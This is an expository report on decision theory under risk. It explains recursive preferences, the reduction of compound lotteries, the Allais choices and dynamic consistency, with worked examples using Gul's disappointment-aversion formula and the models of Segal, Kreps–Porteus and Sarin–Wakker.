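# Recursive preferences: staying consistent over time by rejecting the reduction of compound lotteries

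## Why do agents that violate expected utility change their plans?

An agent with recursive preferences (a person, a firm, or anything else that chooses) ranks uncertain prospects by valuing each stage of uncertainty separately, starting with the last and working back to the first. David Kreps and Evan Porteus published the founding model in 1978. In 1990, Uzi Segal published the version most relevant to what follows.

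Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under risk. Agents that depart from it often make a plan, watch events unfold in a way they had fully allowed for, and then do something else. Agents with recursive preferences stick to their plans, but this requires dropping the assumption, which many treatments state only in passing, that an agent cares about the final probabilities of the outcomes and not about the number of steps it takes to reach them.

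### Lotteries and axioms

A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, such as an 80% chance of 4,000 and a 20% chance of nothing. Here the outcomes are sums of money, and the agent knows all the probabilities. A *compound lottery*, or two-stage lottery, has further lotteries as its prizes, which the agent then plays. For example, an agent might have a 25% chance of playing the lottery above and a 75% chance of getting nothing. This compound lottery has two *stages*, or steps that settle some of the agent's uncertainty. Overall, the agent has a 25% × 80% = 20% chance of getting 4,000 and an 80% chance of getting nothing. Under the *reduction axiom*, a compound lottery is exactly as good as the single lottery with the same final probabilities.

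Expected utility goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Few modern economists favoured the idea until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it in 1947 from axioms about preference (Starmer 2000, *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*). One such set has three axioms. The first is that the agent can rank any two lotteries and its rankings are transitive. The second, continuity, is that if q is better than r and r is better than s, some mixture of q and s is exactly as good as r. The third, the *independence axiom*, is that if p is at least as good as q, mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion preserves the ranking. Mixing means averaging the probabilities, so the result is again a single-stage lottery.

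Starmer credits the independence axiom with most of expected utility theory's empirical content, and most rival theories relax it while keeping the other two axioms. In this report, *non-expected-utility preferences* are complete, transitive rankings of lotteries that violate independence. The axiom still has intuitive appeal. Paul Samuelson argued in 1952 that combining each of two prizes with the same third prize should not "contaminate" the ordering of the original two, since the agent never receives both the third prize and one of the others.

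Samuelson's argument is really about compound lotteries, where the matching principle is called *compound independence* (or *recursivity*). It says that replacing one branch of a compound lottery with a better lottery makes the whole better, whatever the other branches are. For an agent that accepts reduction, this principle is equivalent to the independence axiom for single-stage lotteries, and people often treat them as one. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* states independence in the compound form, so it has to assume reduction to show that the usual choices in Allais's problem violate independence. Without reduction, an agent can satisfy compound independence and still violate the single-stage axiom.

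One more term. The *certainty equivalent* of a lottery is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the lottery.

### The choices that break independence

The French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953 the choices that have troubled expected utility ever since. In their common-ratio form there are two of them:

- 3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of 4,000;
- a 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000.

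In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put both choices to 95 respondents as hypothetical questions. In the first, 80% took the sure 3,000. In the second, 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. Since the same people answered both questions, at least 45% must have chosen with the majority both times.

No expected-utility agent makes both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, taking the sure 3,000 means that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 u(4,000). Taking the 20% chance of 4,000 means that 0.2 u(4,000) is greater than 0.25 u(3,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives the opposite result, that 0.8 u(4,000) is greater than u(3,000). Risk aversion, meaning a utility function that flattens as money grows, can explain either choice but not both. The second pair is the first pair with each option mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. This mixing reverses the agent's ranking,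 which violates the independence axiom.

Hypothetical questions to 95 people would be thin evidence alone, but Starmer lists further experiments with the same result. His stronger point is that experimenters find people switching from the safer option to the riskier one as the chance of winning anything falls. If people were expected-utility maximisers who made mistakes, one would expect about as many switches one way as the other.

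### A formula that produces the switch

It helps to have an agent whose preferences are simple enough to calculate with. Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion (1991) supplies one. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, count it among the best-known non-expected-utility models. Gul's agent compares each outcome with the value of the lottery itself. Outcomes above that value elate it, outcomes below disappoint it, and disappointment counts for more. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, put the condition in a compact form: the value is the point at which expected elation equals (1 + b) times expected disappointment, where b measures the aversion. For a lottery that pays x with probability p and a smaller prize y otherwise, the value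 V therefore solves

$$p(x - V) = (1+b)(1-p)(V - y).$$

V appears on both sides, because the agent's benchmark is the very number it is trying to find. With only two prizes the equation is easy to solve:

$$V = \frac{p\,x + (1+b)(1-p)\,y}{1 + b(1-p)}.$$

The formula reduces to expected utility when b = 0 and describes an agent that seeks elation when b is between −1 and 0. The utility of money here equals the amount of money, which keeps the arithmetic simple and makes V the lottery's certainty equivalent.

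With b = 1 the four options come out as follows.

| Option | Average payout | Value with b = 1 | Share choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 | 80% |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,200 | 2,666.7 | 20% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 750 | 428.6 | 35% |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 800 | 444.4 | 65% |

So this agent makes both majority choices. In Bellini and colleagues' interpretation, the agent behaves as if someone hostile had multiplied the odds of the disappointing results by 1 + b, which is two here. For the 80% gamble, the odds of losing double from 1 to 4 to 2 to 4, so the weight on the 4,000 falls from four fifths to two thirds. The sure 3,000 has no disappointing result, so it keeps its full weight. In the other pair, both options can disappoint. Doubling the odds cuts both weights nearly in half, from 25% to one seventh and from 20% to one ninth, so the gamble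 with the larger prize is still worth more.

With these prizes and this formula, any b above one third gives the same choices as b = 1. The sure 3,000 beats the gamble for all such b, and the 20% chance of 4,000 beats the 25% chance of 3,000 at every admissible b.

### The same choices in a tree

So far the agent has made two separate choices between lotteries, once and for all. Now put them in sequence:

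```
first draw ── 75% ──> nothing
           └─ 25% ──> choose ──> 3,000 for sure
                             └─> gamble: 80% 4,000, 20% nothing
```

Before the first draw, the agent plans what it will choose if it gets through. Suppose it accepts reduction, and so multiplies probabilities. Planning to take the sure sum amounts to a 25% chance of 3,000, which it values at 428.6. Planning to gamble amounts to a 20% chance of 4,000, which it values at 444.4, so it plans to gamble. If it gets through, it must choose between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. It values that gamble at only 2,666.7, so it takes the sure sum instead of gambling as planned.

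The agent has learned nothing that should upset the plan, which was made for precisely this case. Its tastes have not changed either, since it applies the same formula, with the same value of b, at both moments in the tree above. In the older literature on inconsistent choice, preferences change between the plan and the later choice. Lotito's opening example, from Peter Hammond's work of the 1970s, is a person who would like to try a drug and stop, but who will want to go on once addicted.

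An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, when it reaches a later choice, it still prefers what it planned to do there under the plan it ranked highest at the outset. An agent's preferences are *separable* if, at a choice point, they depend only on what can still happen from there. (Many authors, including Hammond and Machina, call this "consequentialism".) The agent in the tree has separable preferences, because once it reaches the later choice it ignores the 75% chance of nothing that it has escaped, but it is not dynamically consistent.

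This can leave the agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose it is offered 435 for sure in place of the whole tree. If it expects to follow its plan, it refuses, because it values the plan at 444.4. But it will not carry out the plan, so by refusing it gets a 25% chance of 3,000, which it values at 428.6, less than the 435 it turned down.

Howard Raiffa gave the classic version of the problem in 1968, using Allais's other pair of choices, and Lotito sets it out in detail. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white. At 8.55 in the morning the agent must say whether, after drawing a white ball, it would take 1 million for sure or a gamble that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. An orange ball pays a prize Q. The draw is at 9.00 and the choice at 9.05. Raiffa asked whether the choice after a white ball would depend on Q, and whether the choice announced at 8.55 would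 differ from the choice at 9.05. It is natural to answer no to both. But if Q is 1 million, the agent is choosing at 8.55 between 1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and most people want the certainty. If Q is nothing, the agent is choosing between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million, and most people want the chance of 5 million. Someone with both of these preferences cannot answer no to both questions. If their choice at 9.05 doesn't depend on Q, taking the million would go back on the plan they make when Q is nothing, and gambling would go back on the plan they make when Q is 1 million.

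The two answers are separability and dynamic consistency. Treating the 8.55 announcement as a choice between single-stage lotteries also assumes reduction. Together, the three assumptions imply the independence axiom. Suppose lottery A is better than lottery B, and a draw leads to a choice between them with probability p and to Q otherwise. Separability means that the agent prefers A if it reaches the choice, whatever Q is. Dynamic consistency means that it prefers, at the outset, the plan to take A. Reduction makes each plan exactly as good as the corresponding single-stage mixture, so A mixed with Q is better than B mixed with Q. Hammond's 1988 theorem builds on similar reasoning. An agent that violates independence must therefore lack at least one of the three properties. For any such violation, whatever formula the agent uses, there is some tree in which it will abandon its plan if it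 multiplies probabilities and ignores past risks.

### Three ways out

An agent can keep to its plan by **letting the past count**. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that a rational agent can be *resolute*, meaning that it picks the best plan at the outset and follows it even where it would otherwise prefer something else when it has to act. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) derives the same behaviour from the preferences themselves. On Machina's view, as Lotito reports it, a risk that the agent has run and survived is something it has consumed, and it remains relevant afterwards. At the choice point Machina's agent therefore still applies its formula to the whole original distribution, including the 75% chance of nothing. It compares 444.4 with 428.6, as before, and gambles. Lotito treats the two proposals as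 substantially equivalent. Both give up separability. With b = 1 the agent gambles if its chance of reaching the choice was below one half, and takes the sure 3,000 if that chance was above one half. Two agents with the same formula and the same options can therefore choose differently because of a draw that is over, and each has to remember the odds of every draw it has survived. The main dispute is whether this is irrational or merely unfamiliar. Raiffa's question about Q is an objection only for someone who already thinks that what might have happened should not matter.

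**Foresee the later choice.** A *sophisticated* agent works out what it will do at each later point and chooses the best plan that it would actually follow. Robert Strotz described this strategy in the 1950s for consumers whose tastes change with time, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra later extended it to non-expected-utility preferences under risk. In the tree, the agent sees that it will take the 3,000, so it values the tree at 428.6 and accepts the offer of 435. Its behaviour never departs from its announced plan, and Lotito points out that in trees like this one it chooses just as an expected-utility agent would, although it still makes the Allais choices when it faces the lotteries outright. But at the outset the agent would still prefer to gamble later, and it knows that it will not. Taking a fixed sum off every prize lowers V by that same sum, so the agent would pay up to about 15.9 (the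 difference between 444.4 and 428.6) for a device that forced it to gamble. It keeps separability and reduction but gives up dynamic consistency as a property of its preferences.

An agent can avoid changing its plan by rejecting the reduction of compound lotteries. The agent planned to gamble because it reduced a 25% chance of an 80% chance to a 20% chance, then ranked the two plans as it ranks the single-stage lotteries. Without reduction, it has no reason to apply that ranking to the tree. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, follows Segal in replacing reduction with compound independence and *time neutrality*, which means that the agent is indifferent between having all the uncertainty settled at the first stage and having it all settled at the second. Such an agent replaces each last-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent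 before it values the stage above (*folding back*). It therefore plans using the same comparison it will make on arrival, and has no reason to change its plan. It also doesn't want a device that would bind it to gamble, because it never ranked that plan higher. Separability and dynamic consistency both survive. So do the Allais choices, since in a single draw the agent still prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. But it no longer treats a 20% chance of 4,000 in one draw as equivalent to the same chance spread over two draws, and it may well pay to have one rather than the other.

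## How does valuing a lottery stage by stage keep plans fixed, and when does it force expected utility?

In *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (1990), Segal asked which conditions on preferences make an agent fold back, and how close those conditions bring the agent to expected utility.

### Segal's conditions

In Dillenberger's compact version of the model, prizes are sums of money between a worst and a best amount, and every lottery has finitely many prizes. The agent learns at the first stage which lottery it will play, and plays it at the second.

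Every single-stage lottery has two compound counterparts, which differ in when the agent learns the result. Take a 20% chance of 4,000. In the late version, the agent knows from the start that it will play this lottery, and it learns the result at the second stage. In the early version, it learns at the first stage whether it gets 4,000 or nothing, so no uncertainty remains at the second stage.

The agent has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of compound lotteries, which meets three conditions:

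- More is better: a larger sure sum beats a smaller one.
- Time neutrality: the early and late versions of any lottery are equally good.
- Compound independence: a better lottery in one branch makes the whole better, and an equally good one leaves the whole exactly as good.

Time neutrality and compound independence already rule out some rankings of single-stage lotteries. One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if it has at least as high a chance of paying each amount or more, and a higher chance for some amount. Raising one prize in a lottery makes the lottery better. By time neutrality, a lottery is as good as its early version, whose branches are all sure sums. Raising the prize puts a larger sure sum in one branch, which improves the early version by compound independence. Raising prizes in this way can turn a lottery into any lottery that dominates it, so the agent always prefers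 the dominating lottery.

The conditions also produce a formula. Let V represent the agent's ranking of single-stage lotteries, and let c(p) be the certainty equivalent of p. Segal proved that the three conditions hold exactly when the agent values a compound lottery that gives lottery p₁ with probability q₁, p₂ with probability q₂ and so on at

$$V\big(c(p_1),q_1;\; c(p_2),q_2;\; \dots;\; c(p_n),q_n\big),$$

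which is the value of a single-stage lottery with the certainty equivalents as its prizes.

The formula follows from the conditions. The agent is indifferent between p₁ and getting c(p₁) for sure, so by compound independence, replacing p₁ with c(p₁) makes the compound lottery no better or worse. Making the same replacement in every branch gives a compound lottery whose prizes are all sure sums. By time neutrality, this is as good as the single-stage lottery with the same sums, which V already ranks.

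Time neutrality requires the agent to use the same V at both stages. Without it, the agent could value the first stage with a different formula and would then care whether it learned a result early or late, as agents can in Kreps and Porteus's model.

### The running example, folded back

In the running example, the agent reaches its choice with probability 25%. Under Gul's formula with b = 1, a 25% chance of any sum, and otherwise nothing, is worth one seventh of that sum. The agent therefore folds back by taking each option's value on arrival and dividing it by seven.

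| Plan | Value on arrival | Value at the outset, folded back | Same final probabilities in one draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the 3,000 | 3,000 | 428.6 | 428.6 |
| Gamble | 2,666.7 | 381.0 | 444.4 |

The agent that changed its mind made its plan using the last column. The recursive agent uses the folded-back values instead, so it prefers the 3,000 both before and after the draw, and it accepts an offer of 435 for the whole tree.

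The drawback of this consistency, shown in the bottom row, is that the agent values a 20% chance of 4,000 at 381.0 in two draws but at 444.4 in one. In a single draw, the agent in effect doubles the odds of disappointment once, which cuts the weight on the 4,000 from 20% to one ninth. With two draws, it doubles the odds at each draw, and the weight falls to two thirds of one seventh, or about 9.5%. Splitting the safe plan into two stages doesn't lower its value, because only one of those stages involves risk.

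With this formula, the agent would give up as much as 63.5 from every prize to have the gamble settled in one draw. That is about a seventh of what the single draw is worth to the agent, so the departure from reduction isn't small.

### Why the plan and the choice agree

Plans stay fixed under any separable preferences that satisfy compound independence, not only those given by Gul's formula. Suppose a draw leads with probability λ to a choice between A and B, and otherwise to some lottery R. On arrival at the choice, an agent with separable preferences ranks A and B by comparing V(A) with V(B). Before the draw, compound independence makes the agent rank the plan to take A against the plan to take B by the same comparison, whatever λ and R are, so the two rankings always agree. In a longer tree, the agent starts with the last choice, replaces it with the certainty equivalent of the best option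 there, and works backwards.

Conversely, an agent that is separable and dynamically consistent in every tree must satisfy compound independence. To show this, we can follow the derivation of the independence axiom from these two properties and leave out the last step, which uses reduction.

Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, compare three ways of relating an agent's initial ranking to its ranking at a later stage. In Segal's model, the agent starts with its later preferences and derives its plans from them. Machina's agent starts with preferences over whole plans and derives its later preferences from those. Karni and Safra's agent applies the same formula to the reduced probabilities at both times. The two rankings may then disagree, so the modeller has to restrict either the formula or the strategies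 available to the agent.

Segal's agent is consistent only because it has no independent opinion at the outset. This is no reason to prefer Machina's agent, which has no independent opinion when it reaches a later stage.

### Why it cannot keep reduction as well

Segal's theorem is that reduction, compound independence and continuity together imply expected utility (for an agent with a complete and transitive ranking). The proof takes a few lines. Suppose p is at least as good as q, and take any third lottery r and any probability λ. By compound independence,

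$$(p,\lambda;\; r,1-\lambda)\;\succeq\;(q,\lambda;\; r,1-\lambda),$$

where each side is a compound lottery and ≽ means "at least as good as". By reduction, each side is exactly as good as the single-stage mixture with the same final probabilities. By transitivity,

$$\lambda p+(1-\lambda)r\;\succeq\;\lambda q+(1-\lambda)r.$$

This is the independence axiom for single-stage lotteries. With continuity, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the utility function.

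In the running example, an agent with Allais's preferences prefers 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. Under compound independence, it must then prefer a 25% chance of getting the 3,000 to a 25% chance of playing the gamble. Under reduction, it must also prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000, but it doesn't. It must therefore reject either compound independence, as the agent that changed its plan did, or reduction.

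In a passage that Dekel and colleagues quote, von Neumann and Morgenstern say that reduction, their axiom on combining successive chances, is probably the critical one. They hoped that someone would find a way to abandon or modify it, to allow for "a specific utility or disutility of gambling", but expected serious mathematical difficulties.

Neither axiom alone restricts how an agent ranks single-stage lotteries, because any such ranking can be extended to compound lotteries so that either axiom holds. Multiplying out the probabilities of each compound lottery and giving it the rank of the resulting single-stage lottery satisfies reduction. Folding back satisfies compound independence. Dekel and colleagues note that for any continuous V that respects stochastic dominance, folding back gives exactly one continuous extension that satisfies compound independence, provided the same V is used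 at both stages, as it is in their formula. So an agent's choices among single-stage lotteries can show that it violates independence, but not which of the two axioms it would violate in a tree.

Many theories of choice under risk drop independence but keep stochastic dominance, which almost everyone accepts. Zimper (2008), in *Revisiting independence and stochastic dominance for compound lotteries*, shows that whether one can do this depends on what counts as a prize. Suppose prizes can themselves be lotteries, compounded any number of times, and the agent ranks them by their own preferences. If the agent accepts reduction, then respecting dominance at every level of compounding is equivalent to independence.

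Zimper's proof first divides the branches of two compound lotteries into matching pieces of equal probability. Dominance then means that one lottery's prize is at least as good as the other's in every piece. When there are two branches and one is the same in both lotteries, dominance is the independence condition. With more branches, reduction lets the agent bundle all but one into a single sub-lottery, and the proof then adds one branch at a time.

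In the running example, the agent that accepts reduction never prefers a smaller chance of the same money, so it respects dominance over sums of money. But it prefers a 25% chance of the gamble to a 25% chance of the 3,000, even though it thinks the 3,000 is the better prize. A theorist who defends dominance on the grounds that nobody should choose worse prizes at the same odds has to explain why that reason doesn't apply when the prizes are lotteries. Zimper quotes the psychologist Duncan Luce, who described two camps. One has largely given up independence and kept reduction without comment. The other, which includes Luce, keeps the principle that better prizes make a better lottery and doubts that people multiply probabilities.

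### Expected utility without the reduction axiom

If an agent can treat the two stages of a lottery differently, "expected utility" can mean several things, and Segal analyses three versions. An agent could, for instance, maximise expected utility at the second stage and use another rule at the first, or do the reverse. It could also maximise expected utility at both stages but with different utility functions. Each stage alone would then fit expected utility, but reduction would fail for the compound lottery.

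Time neutrality closes these gaps. It gives both stages the same V, so if either stage is expected utility, both are, with the same utility function u. A last-stage lottery p then has a certainty equivalent whose utility is the expected utility of p. If the agent gets p with probability Q(p), the value of the whole is

$$\sum_p Q(p)\,u\big(c(p)\big)=\sum_p Q(p)\sum_x p(x)\,u(x).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the final probabilities Q(p)p(x), so reduction holds without being assumed. Together with Segal's theorem, this implies that an agent that meets his three conditions accepts reduction if and only if it maximises expected utility. Even a small violation of independence would require such an agent to stop multiplying probabilities across stages.

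Segal also proposes several *compound dominance* axioms to replace reduction, and shows that each is strictly weaker than reduction. For any single-stage lottery X, the upper set contains the lotteries that stochastically dominate X, and the lower set contains the lotteries that X stochastically dominates. The axioms compare two compound lotteries by the probabilities they assign to these sets, for every X.

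Under reduction, a 20% chance of 4,000, settled entirely at the first stage, is exactly as good as a 25% chance of playing the 80% gamble. A simple rule of this type would not settle the comparison. The chance of leaving the first stage with something at least as good as 4,000 for sure is 20% in the first lottery and zero in the second. The chance of leaving it with something at least as good as the 80% gamble is 20% in the first and 25% in the second. Neither compound lottery is ahead on both counts, so a rule that applies only when one is ahead on every count would leave the agent free to rank them as it liked.

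Segal uses axioms like these to derive expected utility without assuming reduction. He also gives a new derivation of *rank-dependent utility* (his paper also calls it anticipated utility), in which the weight on an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. He takes the two derivations as a sign that rank-dependent utility is, to some extent, a natural extension of expected utility. The first derivation matters more to anyone who hopes to avoid expected utility by dropping reduction. Dropping reduction allows other preferences, but an agent that accepts enough weaker principles in its place must still maximize expected utility.

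### Can the agent ignore the order of events?

In *Management Science*, LaValle and Wapman (1986) claimed in *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!* that independence is necessary for analysing a decision tree recursively. Hazen (1987) replied in the same journal, in *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?*, that most such analyses are perfectly proper without it. On Hazen's view, an agent whose preferences violate independence must not convert the tree into a list of complete strategies with their final probabilities and expect the same answer.

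Hazen's reply fits Segal's model because 381.0 is the value of a tree and 444.4 is the value of its converted form. But it also shows that LaValle and Wapman had a point, since most decision analysts make this conversion without questioning it.

Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, proved that only an expected-utility agent can combine reduction, separability and dynamic consistency. Their result restates Segal's theorem, replacing his compound independence, a condition on how an agent ranks compound lotteries at the outset, with conditions on what the agent does as it moves through a tree.

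So far the recursive agent can simply answer that it doesn't accept reduction. Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, make that answer harder to rely on, because they need neither a reduction axiom nor given probabilities. They assume that the agent folds back and that it doesn't matter whether the analyst draws two consecutive chance events in one order, in the other, or as a single event.

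In one example, an ice-cream vendor's profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. One tree shows the weather first and then the crowd, another shows the crowd first, and a third shows a single chance event with four results. Most people would say these are three drawings of the same problem.

For an agent who uses Gul's formula, they are not. Suppose that warm and cold days are equally likely, that big and small crowds are equally likely, and that the crowd doesn't depend on the weather. On a warm day the vendor earns 900 from a big crowd and nothing from a small one. On a cold day the vendor gets a fixed fee of 450 whatever the crowd. With b = 1, an even chance of two sums is worth one third of the larger plus two thirds of the smaller.

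- Weather first: a warm day is worth 300 and a cold day 450, so the whole is worth 350.
- Crowd first: a big crowd is worth 600 and a small one 150, so the whole is worth 300.
- All at once: the value is 360.

If someone offers the vendor 325 for the day's takings, the vendor refuses in the weather-first tree and accepts in the crowd-first tree. The running example can't show this difference because it has only one prize above zero, and swapping its two draws (the 80% draw first, then the 25% draw) gives 381.0 again.

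Sarin and Wakker show that any agent that folds back and treats the three trees alike must satisfy independence. Folding back in the weather-first tree lets the vendor compare profits on a warm day without considering profits on a cold day, and vice versa, so the events "warm" and "cold" are each separable. Folding back in the crowd-first tree makes "big" and "small" separable too. If all three trees give the same ranking, all four events are separable in that ranking. Because "warm" and "big" overlap, a theorem that Terence Gorman published in 1968 then implies that every event is separable, including each of the four combinations of weather and crowd. This is the form of independence that Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle: if two prospects pay the same outside some event, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on those shared payoffs.

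Independence of this sort gives a value that is a sum of four terms, one for each combination of weather and crowd. This isn't quite expected utility, because money could still be worth more to the vendor in some conditions than in others. To get expected utility, Sarin and Wakker also assume that the agent accepts the swap for all events and has probabilities for all of them. They consider this a small step, and it is the usual setting for choice under risk.

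The swap is the assumption that forces independence. Sarin and Wakker point out that an agent could treat the weather-first tree and the all-at-once tree as equivalent and still violate independence, by using its folded-back value for both. It can't do this once it must also treat the crowd-first tree as equivalent. Where probabilities are given, anyone who accepts reduction accepts the swap, because the order of two events doesn't affect the final probabilities. Sarin and Wakker therefore comment, in discussing Segal, that an agent has to give up something more basic than reduction to fold back with non-expected-utility preferences.

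How much this should worry a defender of recursive preferences depends on what determines the order of events. Sarin and Wakker concede that order may affect how subjects in a psychological experiment perceive events, but they think the swap is "eminently reasonable" in decision analysis, where whoever draws the tree chooses the order arbitrarily. Their argument is convincing if the vendor learns everything at once in the evening, but much less so if the vendor learns the weather at dawn and sees the crowd at noon, because then only one of the trees describes what happens to the vendor. The recursive agent therefore needs an account of which stages are real, and can't draw them in whatever order is convenient.

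### Can the agent use the same kind of formula throughout?

Four years later, Sarin and Wakker returned to the subject in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (1998). They let the agent care about the order of events, fix one tree with one order, and ask whether a non-expected-utility theory can describe the agent's behaviour everywhere in that tree.

Their example is a firm that decides whether to produce something, learns whether its unit costs are high or low, and then decides how to market the product without knowing the size of the market. The firm can fold back from the marketing decision, or it can write out complete instructions beforehand and value each set in one step. *Sequential consistency* requires that if the firm uses one family of formulas to fold back, its values for complete sets of instructions also fit a formula from that family. The formula may differ at different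 points in the decision, and the values may depend on the order in which the firm learns things, so the condition neither assumes nor implies reduction.

Sarin and Wakker's main argument for it is that people adopt a family because they find its axioms convincing, so it would be odd for them to violate those axioms whenever they commit themselves in advance. A more practical argument is that economists who derive results from a family of formulas would like those results to apply however someone describes the decision. The effect varies widely between families.

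| Family | How it can depart from expected utility | Stages where it still can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple priors | Uses the lowest expected utility over a set of possible probabilities | All |
| Rank-dependent utility | Weights outcomes by rank as well as probability | Last only |
| Betweenness | Requires only that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either | First only |
| Weighted utility | Multiplies each probability by a weight that depends on the outcome | None |
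| All continuous rankings in which more is better | In any way | All |

Multiple priors can depart from expected utility and still give a lottery the same value stage by stage as all at once, because the worst case for the whole tree combines the worst cases at each node. Suppose the chance of getting through a first draw is between 20% and 30%, the chance of then winning 4,000 is between 70% and 90%, and utility equals money. Folding back gives 70% of 4,000, or 2,800, and then 20% of that, or 560. Multiplying first gives a lowest overall chance of 14%, which is also worth 560. This works only if the set of overall probabilities contains every combination of the probabilities at the separate nodes. Multiple priors also can't accommodate Allais's choices when the odds are known, because a set with one member gives ordinary expected utility.

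Rank-dependent utility conflicts with folding back at the first stage. In the firm's complete list of results, the weight on "high cost, big market" may depend on how many other results are better, including results under low cost. But a firm that folds back must compare results under high cost without regard to what low cost would bring. So the weights within the high-cost branch can't change when a low-cost result moves above a high-cost result in the ranking, and this forces the first-stage weights to behave like ordinary probabilities. The last-stage weights don't have to. In one of Sarin and Wakker's examples, the firm puts 40% of the weight on the better result and 60% on the worse within each branch, and then takes a plain average of the two branches.

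Betweenness theories can use a different expected-utility formula for each level of overall value. But separability means that the firm's ranking of results within a branch can't change with overall value, so these theories must use a single expected-utility formula within the branch. Only the weights on the branches can vary. Weighted utility is a betweenness theory that keeps the probabilities fixed and varies the utilities. Folding back rules out that variation, so weighted utility becomes expected utility.

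These results restrict Segal's agent more than the table suggests, because time neutrality gives it the same V at both stages. If it is rank-dependent, the requirement to use expected utility at the first stage extends to the last, and if it satisfies betweenness, the requirement at the last stage extends to the first. Gul's formula belongs to the betweenness family, so the agent in the running example, which uses b = 1 at both stages, violates sequential consistency with respect to that family.

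The agent can accept this more easily than the charge that it cares about the order of events. Gul's axioms are about single-stage lotteries, and an agent can accept them there without applying them to trees, which it regards as different objects. It remains separable and dynamically consistent in every tree, so it never abandons a plan. The last row of the table is the relevant one for Segal. If the agent requires only that its values for complete sets of instructions be continuous and increasing in money, it can fold back with any formula that has those properties. The inconvenience is for the economist, who can't apply a theorem about betweenness preferences over single-stage lotteries to the same agent's ranking of multi-stage plans.

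## How can the same risk be worth more if it is settled earlier or later?

Segal's agent uses the same formula at both stages, so it doesn't care whether it learns the result of a lottery today or next month. In Kreps and Porteus's 1978 model, the agent maximises expected utility at every date, but it may care a lot about timing because the utility function it applies to a risk can depend on when it learns the result.

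### Lotteries with dates

Kreps and Porteus's agent chooses among *temporal lotteries*, which are probability trees with a date at each branching. At every date before the last, the agent faces a lottery whose prizes come in pairs: a payoff now, and another temporal lottery that starts at the next date. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, in *Subjective Recursive Expected Utility*, give a compact version of the model, which they extend to agents that have to supply their own probabilities. At the last date the agent has an ordinary utility function. At an earlier date t, the utility of a pair is

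$$U_t = u_t\big(z_t,\; E[U_{t+1}]\big),$$

where z is the payoff now and u increases with the expected utility of what comes later. If a draw at date t decides which pair the agent gets, the agent takes the expectation of this utility over the draw. It then does the same at the date before, and so on back to the start. In the most general version, utility can also depend on payoffs the agent has already received, which allows for habits.

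The independence axiom holds within each date, provided the mixing draw happens at that date. It doesn't cover replacing a draw today with one tomorrow.

Whether the agent wants to know early depends on how u responds to its second argument. With today's payoff held fixed, h(v) is the utility today of an expected later utility v. Suppose a fair coin decides whether later utility is 0 or 100. If the coin lands today, the agent values the gamble at the average of h(0) and h(100). If it lands tomorrow, expected later utility is 50 today, so the agent values the gamble at h(50).

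| h(v) | Coin lands today | Coin lands tomorrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v²/100 (convex) | 50 | 25 |
| v (linear) | 50 | 50 |
| 10√v (concave) | 50 | 70.7 |

If h is convex, the average of h is at least h of the average, so the agent prefers early resolution. If h is concave, the inequality reverses and the agent prefers to wait, as someone who enjoys hoping might. If h is linear, the two are equal and the agent is indifferent.

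We can also express these differences as chances of winning. The convex agent finds a 25% chance of winning the 100, settled today, as good as a 50% chance settled tomorrow, while the concave agent would want a 70.7% chance today. *Temporal Risk* uses matching probabilities like these to measure attitudes to timing. It reports two experiments with lotteries that pay on a fixed date but are settled either now or later.

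In effect, the agent applies the utility function v to tomorrow's risks and h(v) to today's. If h is convex, the agent is less averse to today's risks than to tomorrow's. Preferring early resolution therefore means tolerating a risk more when it resolves soon than when it resolves late.

### Dates and Allais's choices

This freedom doesn't produce Allais's choices. Suppose later utility is money divided by 40, so 3,000 gives 75 and 4,000 gives 100. The agent with the concave h then has the following values today.

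| Option | Draw today | Draw tomorrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 for sure | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 80.0 | 89.4 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 20.0 | 44.7 |

The agent takes the safer option in both choices if the draws happen today, and the riskier option in both if they happen tomorrow. An experimenter who held the draws for the first choice today and those for the second tomorrow would therefore see Allais's pattern, but no Kreps–Porteus agent shows it when all the draws happen on the same date.

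Segal's agent can make Allais's choices because it drops independence within a stage, but it keeps time neutrality. Kreps and Porteus's agent drops time neutrality instead and keeps independence within a date. Both agents fold back and reject reduction. Segal showed that an agent that folds back must accept reduction if it keeps both independence and time neutrality. An agent can also drop both, as in a class of preferences that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin described in 1989.

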